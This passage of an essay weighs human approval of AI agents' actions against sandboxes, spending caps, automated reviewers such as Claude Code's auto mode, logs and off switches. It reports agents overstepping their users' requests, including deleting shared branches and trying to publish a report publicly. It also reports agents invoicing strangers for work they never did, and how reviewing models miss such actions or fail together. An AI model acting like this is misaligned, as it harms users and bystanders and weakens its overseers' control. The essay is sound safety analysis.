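This strongly supports keeping people between a computer's output and a nuclear launch, but it is weaker support for the approval steps in consumer products. The people who checked the alarm had more than one source of evidence and every reason to take it seriously, and such alarms were rare. Someone who approves an agent's command may be looking at the fortieth request of the day, with only the agent's description as evidence. A later section examines how well people do in that position.

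### What the user knows

An approval step also lets a person supply a fact that the agent lacks. When the tester's dot prepared a forgotten invoice, the tester might have known that the editor had agreed to a lower fee over lunch. Better reasoning by the model would not have uncovered such an agreement, because only two people would have known about it.

The same story can also support the other side, because the tester had forgotten the bill and the dot found it. An agent that reads all of a user's apps will often have more of the relevant facts than the user remembers. Its advantage is even greater with technical commands, which many users can't read. So the argument from local knowledge is strong for actions that involve other people or the user's own purposes, such as deciding what to promise a client, but weak for many of the commands that coding agents ask people to approve.

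This argument also supports having agents ask questions as much as having them seek approval. An agent that asks whether the fee has changed is more likely to find out than one that shows a finished invoice and waits for approval.

### Goals that nobody can check

The arguments so far may weaken as agents make fewer mistakes and gain access to more information, but the argument from unverified goals gets stronger. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, but nobody can yet inspect the finished model and establish its goals. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that people could trace older software's behaviour to a particular piece of code, whereas nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or to the numbers inside it.

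A model with goals its users would reject could behave well for as long as people were checking, so a good record isn't enough to show that a model can safely act without permission. The more capable such a model was, the more damage it could do once people stopped checking.

An approval step shows a person an agent's proposed action, but the concern is the purpose behind it. Mitchell and colleagues note that operations which seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. A person who approves them one at a time may never see the combination. If a very capable model did have bad goals, approval steps would offer little protection. Unverified goals are a better reason to limit what any one agent can access and to make sure people can stop it than to require approval.

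### When silence means no

Waiting for permission has an advantage that doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill. An agent that has to wait does nothing while its user is asleep, confused or suspicious, much as many trains brake by themselves if the driver stops responding. With direct access, the agent carries on, and stopping it in time depends on somebody noticing a problem and finding the off switch. Waiting also keeps the feedback distance short, as Buterin wanted. Waiting matters more if an agent can copy itself, because switching off one copy leaves the rest running.

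The default works only if the agent can't get around the approval step. An instruction to ask first has the same weakness as the Automaton's constitution, so the program running the agent should withhold the password until a person approves.

### Who holds this view, and in what form

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) took the same position a few months after Mitchell and colleagues. But people who want humans to stay in charge disagree about what that requires.

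Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal known as one of the godfathers of AI, would prefer that the most capable systems not be agents. In remarks that appear in the Boston Global Forum's *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?*, he said that continuing to build agents on the current path is "playing Russian roulette with humanity". In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and attach a probability to each answer. A biologist could ask which of two explanations for a disease is more likely, and then decide what to do about it.

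Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guard on other people's agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and the agent's software would block the action if the chance was too high. Even this very cautious proposal would therefore have a model, rather than a person, approve some actions. The hope is that a model with no goals of its own would have no reason to give a misleading estimate. That would be an improvement if it worked, but somebody would still have to verify that the model had no goals.

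Microsoft wants people to stay in control of its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, meant to guide development from 2027. The aim is for people to keep "meaningful control" over the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the draft bans certain actions and that Microsoft is asking for feedback on it.

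Microsoft's draft code of conduct is meant for later models, so it is too early to know how well a model would follow it. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code applies to Microsoft's own models but not to the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. A business that rents one of those models cannot rely on the code for assurance about how it will behave.

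In an essay published in October, Nadella starts from the possibility that a model will misbehave whatever its developer has promised. He proposes treating models as insider risks, the term security staff use for employees and contractors whose legitimate access lets them do damage. These people may be malicious, but they may also make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. Companies have managed this risk for decades by giving each employee an identity, limiting their access and logging their actions.

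Nadella would do the same with models, in order to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He says the controls must be outside the model, in line with a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He also wants every meaningful action to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and no model to be the only check on its own work. He accepts that models can test one another, but warns that one opaque model watching another only produces "nested black boxes", which is a fair objection to relying on Bengio's guard alone.

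Nadella's list requires that an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, but not that a person approves each action. He aptly compares this to an emergency brake, which helps only if someone is there to pull it. The advice may be right, but it also suits the business of Microsoft, which sells cloud services and security software.

Nadella repeated the point in Sydney in November. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) spells out what I think many defenders of permission have in mind.

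Many clever employees can't spend their company's money, because ability and authority are separate matters. A brilliant analyst, for example, doesn't get signing rights over the treasury account. Wen's complaint that the smartest system ever built can't buy a $5 server is therefore less paradoxical than it sounds.

### If one developer holds back

Even if a developer accepts these arguments, its competitors may not. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considered a plan much like Bengio's, in which AI systems only supply information and people approve and carry out every action. Branwen expects such "tool AIs" to lose to agents because waiting for people makes them slower and less valuable to customers. Branwen also expects them to be less intelligent, because they can only use what people give them, while an agent can try something, see what happens and choose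 what to look into next.

Mitchell also recognizes the commercial pressure, and said in the podcast that a company that moves slowly to be responsible can lose its users to a competitor and drop out of the field. In their paper, she, Ghosh and their colleagues acknowledge that artificial general intelligence, which several companies are trying to build, might be fully autonomous by its nature. They answer that people should still keep some control over it, but don't explain how to hold companies to that aim.

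Branwen's point about intelligence is a good argument against Bengio's plan but a weaker one against approval steps. Kouka approves every command his agent runs, and the agent still learns from the ones that fail, though waiting for approval slows it down. Customers may accept the delay when they would have to pay for the agent's mistakes themselves, which is presumably one reason companies sell business agents that ask for approval by default. They have much less reason to accept it when the mistakes would harm strangers.

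For harm to strangers, the objection shows that voluntary restraint is not enough, which supports common rules as much as it supports giving up on restraint. The economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu describes a case where everyone would gain from a common rule. In *Two models for agentic AI*, he compares AI agents in a dispute to drivers in a game of chicken, who speed towards each other to see who will swerve. An agent trained to win never swerves, so each side is tempted to use one, but if both do, they crash. Acemoglu would rather have AI advise people and leave the confrontation to them.

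Rules on AI agents can have an effect even if they don't bind developers. This matters because common rules are hard to agree across borders, and anyone can already download a capable model and remove its restrictions. A bank that must identify its customers has to do so whichever model they use, and domain registrars and hosting companies could be required to do the same. An agent from a careless developer would then meet the same requirement as any other when it tried to open an account.

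### The cost of work not done

Withholding access also harms people, and that harm is easy to overlook. If an agent deletes a company's records, the owner is furious and the story may reach the news. If a clinic never gets the scheduling program that an agent could have built, nobody knows to complain. Drug regulators face the same imbalance, because they can identify the people harmed by a bad drug they approve but not most of the people harmed when they delay a good one.

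Some of the benefits that Mitchell and colleagues list would disappear if the agent had to keep asking for permission. For example, an agent that helps a blind person navigate busy staircases would be useless, and possibly dangerous, if it paused for approval before every action.

Defenders of permission can concede this example without weakening their case much. The blind user agreed to the arrangement by setting out with the guide, can stop at any moment and bears most of the risk. The case for asking is stronger when an agent saves one person time and others suffer from its mistakes. If a shopkeeper's agent sends ten thousand unwanted emails, the shopkeeper may save an afternoon, but the recipients, at a minute each, lose about 167 hours in total.

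Supporters of human permission can also reply that people can usually recover from a delay, but not from a catastrophe. This is true of work that can wait until morning, but a patient can die before a treatment arrives, and requiring permission for every action would slow the search for that treatment. In medical research, it would probably make more sense to let agents read the literature and analyse the data freely, but require a doctor's permission before anything reaches a patient.

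## The case for replacing approval with limits, automated checks and records

A hospital that requires a doctor's permission only before something reaches a patient already lets an agent take other actions without approval. Some people would make this the general rule for agents. A person would decide in advance what an agent may do, be able to see what it is doing and stop it, and approve only the few actions where a mistake would be serious or permanent.

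### Why not approve everything?

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approved fewer actions individually but stepped in more often. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, new users interrupted the agent in roughly 5% of turns and experienced users in roughly 9%. Anthropic's researchers concluded that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". They would rather have rules focus on whether someone is in a position to monitor the agent and intervene.

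The figures show that experienced users supervise agents differently, but not that they supervise them better. An interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions each group let through, and some interruptions may have come too late. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping.

Microsoft took a similar position in March 2026, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on the security of agents. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer, according to the second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety with a companion report on managing agents. In their submissions, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity warned of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after answering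 many similar requests.

All three companies sell agents, so they would gain from looser rules. The Singapore Consensus is harder to dismiss for that reason, because its hundred-odd contributors include academics and government safety institutes as well as AI developers. Bengio, who would prefer that the most capable systems not be agents, sat on its steering committee. Yet the companion report accepts that as agents' tasks grow longer, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". It recommends that humans decide at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and would let developers relax approval for agents that have proved reliable. Singapore's technology regulator lists four occasions for asking a person: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any boundary the user has set.

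Most of these ideas predate the products. In a 2023 OpenAI paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues wanted people to approve actions such as a large, irreversible payment. But they saw that people with many requests to answer have little time for each, and asked how to keep review from becoming a "rubber stamp". For less serious actions, they suggested giving users a ledger of what the agent had done, which slows the agent much less than approval does. Actions that people review only afterwards should then be easier to reverse than those they approve in advance.

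Most people who hold this view would keep some approval steps. They see human attention as scarce and want to use it where it does the most good. Like the more moderate defenders of permission, they care most about actions that nobody can undo. The two sides still disagree about how much to trust limits, automated checks and records to replace a person for all other actions.

### Limits set in advance

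Suppose the owner of the hiking guide wants an agent to run the site all summer without asking about each update. The owner could start by putting the agent in a sandbox, so that it can't read personal files such as tax returns or connect to computers it doesn't need. Anthropic's engineers, whom Bengio and colleagues cite, argue that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections, because an agent could escape if only one were restricted.

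A sandbox doesn't prevent harm done through the access the agent needs for its work. The hiking agent has to reach the web host and the subscribers, and a sandbox can't distinguish useful emails from misleading ones. The company that makes or hosts the agent usually runs the sandbox, but someone who installs an open-source agent on a laptop has to set one up. Huawei's cloud business warns that without isolation, the open-source agent OpenClaw runs with its user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent gains control of the whole machine.

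The owner could also give the agent a token that works only for this site and expires at the end of the month. The agent then can't delete the owner's other sites, and a stolen or forgotten token stops working within a month. Google Cloud goes further by tying an agent's credentials to one computing environment, so they don't work elsewhere. If the service that issues the token offers ones this narrow, the owner chooses what the token allows and the service enforces that choice. But a token that lets the agent update trail information also lets it falsely report that a washed-out bridge is open.

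A monthly spending cap of $60 would prevent a runaway bill. The owner sets it, and the wallet or card company should enforce it. The cap wouldn't prevent harm from actions that cost almost nothing, such as sending ten thousand unwanted emails.

Finally, the owner could prohibit some actions, such as transferring the domain name. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common way to arrange such rules. The software first blocks any prohibited action, and nothing can overrule this. It then allows actions on a list of safe ones and sends the rest to a person. The agent's developer usually writes the first prohibitions, and a business can add its own. Prohibitions don't cover actions that nobody thought to list. They also forbid actions rather than results, so an agent barred from doing something might persuade a person to do it instead, as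 Shavit and colleagues point out.

Huang and Zhou recommend nesting such limits, with a sandbox innermost and a budget cap outermost, so that each layer contains damage the one inside it lets through. But every limit also rules out some useful work. If the hiking agent can reach only the web host, it can't look up which trails are closed. Huang and Zhou say the hard part is finding the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job.

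These limits are predictable. A $60 cap blocks a $61 payment however good the agent's reasons are. But they can't stop the agent from taking a permitted action that the user didn't want.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Automated action review uses a second model, instead of a person, to allow or block each action. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic explained in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026.

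The agent can read and search files without review because reading doesn't change anything, and it can edit files in the project folder without review because programmers keep a history of changes there. Almost everything else goes to the reviewing model, including running commands, fetching web pages and using outside services.

In the first stage of the review, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it looks at the same information again and reasons through the case before deciding. It has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as permanently destroying data, sending private data elsewhere or turning off logs. It also has a short list of exceptions and must consider whether the user authorised this particular action.

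In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent found branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode should block that command, because deletion is permanent and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removes the results because a prompt injection would usually arrive in them. A separate check scans the results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. The drawback is that the reviewer can lack relevant information. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer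 can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running unattended, it stops.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A narrow network limit could also have prevented this, but only if someone had foreseen that the agent might use that site.

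### How often is it wrong?

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work and found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The company also collected 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked for or allowed. Auto mode missed about nine of them (17%).

With a sample of only 52, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Auto mode might do worse on those cases.

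In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) may not intend to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A better model may help, but the strongest reason to keep asking the user about some actions is that some requests are ambiguous to everyone except the person who made them.

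The practical effect of the two error rates depends on how common overreach is. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one action in a thousand goes too far. Out of 10,000 actions, about ten would be overreach, and auto mode would stop eight of them and miss two. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. That is tolerable, because after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again. Whether two misses are tolerable depends on what other safeguards there are against serious damage.

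Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reads every request. It says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems.

By August, Anthropic had given the reviewing model more information, such as whether an action would send code to a public or a private place. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the model on synthetic attacks before and after the changes, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to attacks Anthropic had seen. The 7% can't be compared directly with March's 17%, because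 the 7% is for synthetic attacks and the 17% is for agents that overstepped while trying to help.

### From option to default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and small-team plans on August 14, 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. At first, large companies had to turn it on themselves. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The section on human approval examines this comparison.

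Other developers have made similar choices. OpenAI offers automated review in its coding agent Codex and in Dots. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the coding tool Cursor added its own version because people who see too many requests stop reading them carefully.

A default matters more than an option because many people never change it. Someone who chose auto mode in March had probably read something about its limits, but many who have had it by default since August may not know that a model is making these decisions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but users who don't know a model is deciding need that advice most and are probably the least likely to see it.

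Even enthusiastic customers of auto mode still make some decisions themselves. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies for Anthropic's blog. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding and once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. But he switches it off when the agent reviews a colleague's code, so he can read each comment before it goes out. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checks every tool call himself when an agent works on live systems.

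Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their praise is weak evidence that auto mode is safe. Their exceptions are more informative. All three engineers want a person to decide when a mistake would affect other people or be hard to repair, and defenders of permission would require approval in roughly the same cases.

### When to bring in a person

Escalation means handing a decision to a person when the agent is unsure or an automated check has blocked it too often. The agent can then get facts that only the user knows, such as whether an editor agreed to a lower fee. Either the agent or the program around it escalates, but someone has to be available to answer.

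Anthropic says an agent that stops at every possible question gives up "most of the autonomy that makes it useful", while one that never stops risks misreading what its user wants. On the most complex tasks, according to Resilient Cyber, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. But an agent won't ask if it is confidently wrong or has a reason to avoid the question. A fixed rule, such as checking with a person before any payment above $100, covers both cases because it applies whether or not the agent has doubts.

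### Logs, undo and the off switch

Logs let people find out what an agent did, repair the damage and change the rules, but they don't prevent harm by themselves. The agent's developer has to build the log, and the business that uses the agent has to protect the log from tampering. Bengio and colleagues say it should record the agent's tool calls, with their details and results, and as far as possible the agent's reasons. The log will often contain private information, so Google recommends securing it separately.

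The greater weakness is that few people want to read a log with thousands of lines about a website. Shavit and colleagues suggested that a second model read the log and raise an alarm, but noted that this could double the cost of running the agent if the second model is as large as the first. Closer monitoring also requires somebody to keep and examine more of the user's data.

Undo limits the damage from mistakes that somebody notices. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse a whole group at once, which is safer than leaving a job half undone. Whoever controls the system where the agent acted has to provide the undo feature. The hiking site's host could restore yesterday's page in a minute, but that wouldn't help a hiker who had already set out for the washed-out bridge. Undo also can't take back a sent email or a password that a stranger has seen.

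An off switch prevents further harm, though stopping an agent halfway can cause problems too. Shavit and colleagues imagine someone shutting down an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations. They suggest that the agent prepare a message in advance, so that a separate program can tell the two guests what happened. They also want the company that runs an agent, or the data centre that hosts it, to be able to stop it if its user can't or won't.

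The off switch has to be out of the agent's reach, and people have to be willing to use it. A business may hesitate to stop an agent that handles all its orders over one odd payment. IBM's researchers therefore propose a "containment ladder", which Bengio and colleagues recommend as a more proportionate response. The business can first slow the agent's tool calls, then cut it off from sensitive systems, and shut it down only if the problem is critical.

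All of this requires somebody to notice the problem. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies quickly tightened containment after agents reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, but that the companies' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the agents can do.

### Do the layers fail together?

Supporters of this approach admit that every mechanism misses something and rely on having several. How much that helps depends on whether the mechanisms miss the same things. The share of harmful actions that gets past two checks is

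share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are unrelated, the second misses 10% of what gets past the first, so only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second misses half of what gets past the first, 5% get through. If the two make exactly the same mistakes, 10% get through, the same as with one check.

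This calculation applies when either check can block an action by itself. Auto mode blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it, so adding the second stage makes it less strict. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses deliberately, because an agent blocked at about one in twelve harmless steps would be tiresome to use.

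A spending cap and a reviewing model are likely to fail for different reasons. The model might misread what a user agreed to, but the card company will still refuse a payment above the cap. A hurried administrator could still cause both to fail by setting the cap too high and turning off half the model's rules.

Two models are more likely to fail together. Shavit and colleagues warned that an input which makes an agent malfunction may do the same to the model that monitors it. They also noted that models with similar training data tend to have similar weaknesses. Yet UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

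Auto mode avoids part of the problem because its reviewer doesn't receive the tool results that might have misled the agent. But in March the reviewer was also a Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. If both models interpret "clean up" as including deletion, hiding the tool results won't help. A reviewer from another company might make somewhat different mistakes, though it would probably have been trained on much of the same text.

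Errors can also coincide across users. Shavit and colleagues imagine a company whose loan-approval chatbots fail 1% of the time, with a few employees to handle those cases. If a shared fault makes all the chatbots fail at once, the employees can't cope and lending stops. A reviewing model that many people use by default carries a similar risk, because a software update could introduce the same new mistake into all their reviews at once. Human reviewers make plenty of mistakes, but they don't all start making the same one at the same time.

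Automated review and logs also depend on what UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. This affects sandboxes and spending caps less, because they can block an action even if nobody understands why the agent attempted it.

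This matters most for a model with goals its users would reject. The Singapore companion report covers agents that malfunction, fall under an attacker's control or are misused. Bengio and colleagues state that it doesn't address agents that work exactly as their developers built them but effectively pursue the wrong goals. The agreement behind the report therefore offers little reassurance to someone who worries mainly about unverified goals.

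The case for giving up most approvals is therefore good when the outer limits are tight enough to keep the damage from a missed action tolerable, as with an agent that can edit one website and spend $60. It is much weaker when an agent has access to a company's live systems and only a reviewing model restrains it. An outsider often can't tell which of these setups a business uses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. These would be more useful if they also listed the limits that still apply when the model is wrong.

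### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Most coding assistants and shopping agents fall outside that category.

The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to ignore, override or reverse a system's output, and to step in or halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The Act also expects overseers to watch for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. It expects stronger oversight for systems with more autonomy or greater risks.

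Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest with systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An employer whose agent sorts job applications could comply without approving every decision, as long as a competent person could follow what the agent was doing and reverse it. Article 14 is therefore closer to Anthropic's advice than to a rule requiring approval of each action, though a stop button would hardly count as effective oversight if nobody was monitoring the agent.

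Under the Act, these duties were originally to start on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, but the EU has moved to postpone that date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date would move from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

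## Is the limit ability or permission?

Wen's case depends on the factual claim that AI models can already do work people would pay for, and that lack of permission is the main thing stopping them. If that is true, giving today's models more access should produce a lot more finished work. If the limit is ability, more access will mainly produce more mistakes, and the work will have to wait for better models.

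To test whether ability or permission is the limit, a company could keep the model the same and let a randomly chosen half of its programmers turn off approval, then compare how much work each half finishes. It could also keep the access the same and swap in a better model. Both changes might help, so the size of each effect matters. Both might also have little effect if something else is holding up the work.

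### Evidence for a deployment overhang

The best-known evidence that permission is the limit comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people supervise its agents. The study measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user. The median stretch, or "turn", lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

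The longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model release. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models don't fully explain the increase, and that users were also learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

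Anthropic says models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, OpenAI and Nadella make a similar argument.

The smooth rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because people take time to trust a new model. A programmer may need weeks with a better model to discover that it can handle a longer job, so a sudden gain in ability could also produce a gradual rise in turn length. The longest turns then got shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to a doubling of the user base and to people returning from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. The AI newsletter Latent Space adds that turn length rebounded with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, as one would expect if ability mattered.

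The approval figures have a different problem. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

Anthropic also compares the longest turns in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes, with a measure from the research organisation METR called a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was a leading model in early 2026 but is now old. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. A model can finish a five-hour human task in twenty minutes, so a 42-minute turn does not necessarily mean that the model is using only a seventh of its potential.

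The study's list of reasons why Claude stops is more direct evidence. In a sample of 500,000 turns, which Claude classified, 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or other access and 11% were to get approval, so 23% were for some form of permission. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and another 13% were to clarify a vague request. In those cases the agent needed information about what the user wanted, which more access or a better model would not necessarily have provided. The count probably leaves out mid-turn permission prompts, so permission may cause more of the waiting than 23% suggests.

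### What happened when people stopped approving

Claude Code's auto mode comes closer to an experiment that changes permission but keeps the model the same. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. If auto mode caused the whole difference, each pull request now takes 80% of the time it used to, so approval had been taking up a fifth of the time. Most companies would want that gain, but it doesn't show that the need for permission was holding back most of the work.

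The 25% may also overstate the effect of auto mode, because these users chose it. They may use agents more heavily or have work that suits agents better, in which case they would have shipped more pull requests anyway. The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of output, since an agent can split one change into three.

The comparison could also understate the effect of permission, because many people who don't use auto mode aren't carefully approving each action either. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and users approve 97% of the prompts they do see. The 25% figure therefore comes partly from comparing people who use auto mode with people who also don't read the requests.

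Anthropic could get a much better estimate from its August 2026 decision to make auto mode the default. It could compare output before and after the change for people who began using auto mode because of it, since they didn't choose the mode the way earlier users did.

### Agents with a bank account and nobody to ask

The sceptics' best evidence comes from experiments in which agents had nearly everything Wen says they lack. The newest is *Make Me a Million-Bench* by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). No human could help. The agents had to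 think of something to sell, find customers and deliver within 24 hours.

After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales. Two of its businesses, Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk, made four sales each, while Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, put Claude's revenue at $698. Since its five businesses lost a total of $1,013, Claude took in about 41 cents for every dollar it spent.

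Astra came first by losing the least, an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing in three days. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable plan, a conclusion that Andon Labs thought was based more on pessimism than on data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier version of the same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Evidently, excellent mathematical ability doesn't guarantee that a model can make sales.

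But most human founders would also lose money in their first three days. Andon Labs had no human founders for comparison, and it banned cold outreach, which is how many small firms find their first customers. The test is therefore good evidence that access alone doesn't bring quick profits, but we can't infer much from it about what these agents could earn in a year. Faisal also reports that Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service. An agent with a bank account can evidently still refuse some actions because of how its developer trained it, and that limit isn't clearly one of ability or permission.

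Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with fewer rules and worse results. Seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Another, running on the model Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, and then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. (Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.)

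These tests are the nearest substitute for an earnings record for Wen's automatons, because Wen was vague about which strategies made money and the blockchain doesn't show what a payment was for. In the Bottleneck Labs test, the seven agents used about $2,800 worth of computing to run their models, or $400 each. An automaton that started with $300 and paid for its own model at that rate would have run out of money after about 54 hours.

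### Vending machines, a shop and a café

In Project Vend, Anthropic let Andon Labs put an AI-run vending machine in its office. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the first model gave goods away, turned down good deals and hallucinated that it had a body. By late 2025, the best models could run vending machines at a profit. But Anthropic and Andon Labs had also given the agent new tools, including web browsing and better inventory tracking, so the machine's record can't show how much of the improvement came from ability and how much from access.

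The profits depended on reasonably well-behaved customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another of the company's machines, which went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI to give away all its stock.

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The AI can do many of the separate tasks involved. When the café needed a barista, the AI posted the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers (Fortune, 2026). Yet in November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the model often cost as much as the day's takings or more.

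A human manager might also struggle with the rent and wages, so the losses aren't all evidence about AI, but other failures clearly are. In August, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the staff policy it had written. More access to the shop's accounts wouldn't have helped it remember the policy.

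### The same access with a better model

Simulations make it easier to keep access constant. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible while dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of $9,619. The later GPT-6 Astra had the same powers and averaged $15,515, which is 61% more. Newer models don't always improve this much. Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937, a difference well within the margin of error.

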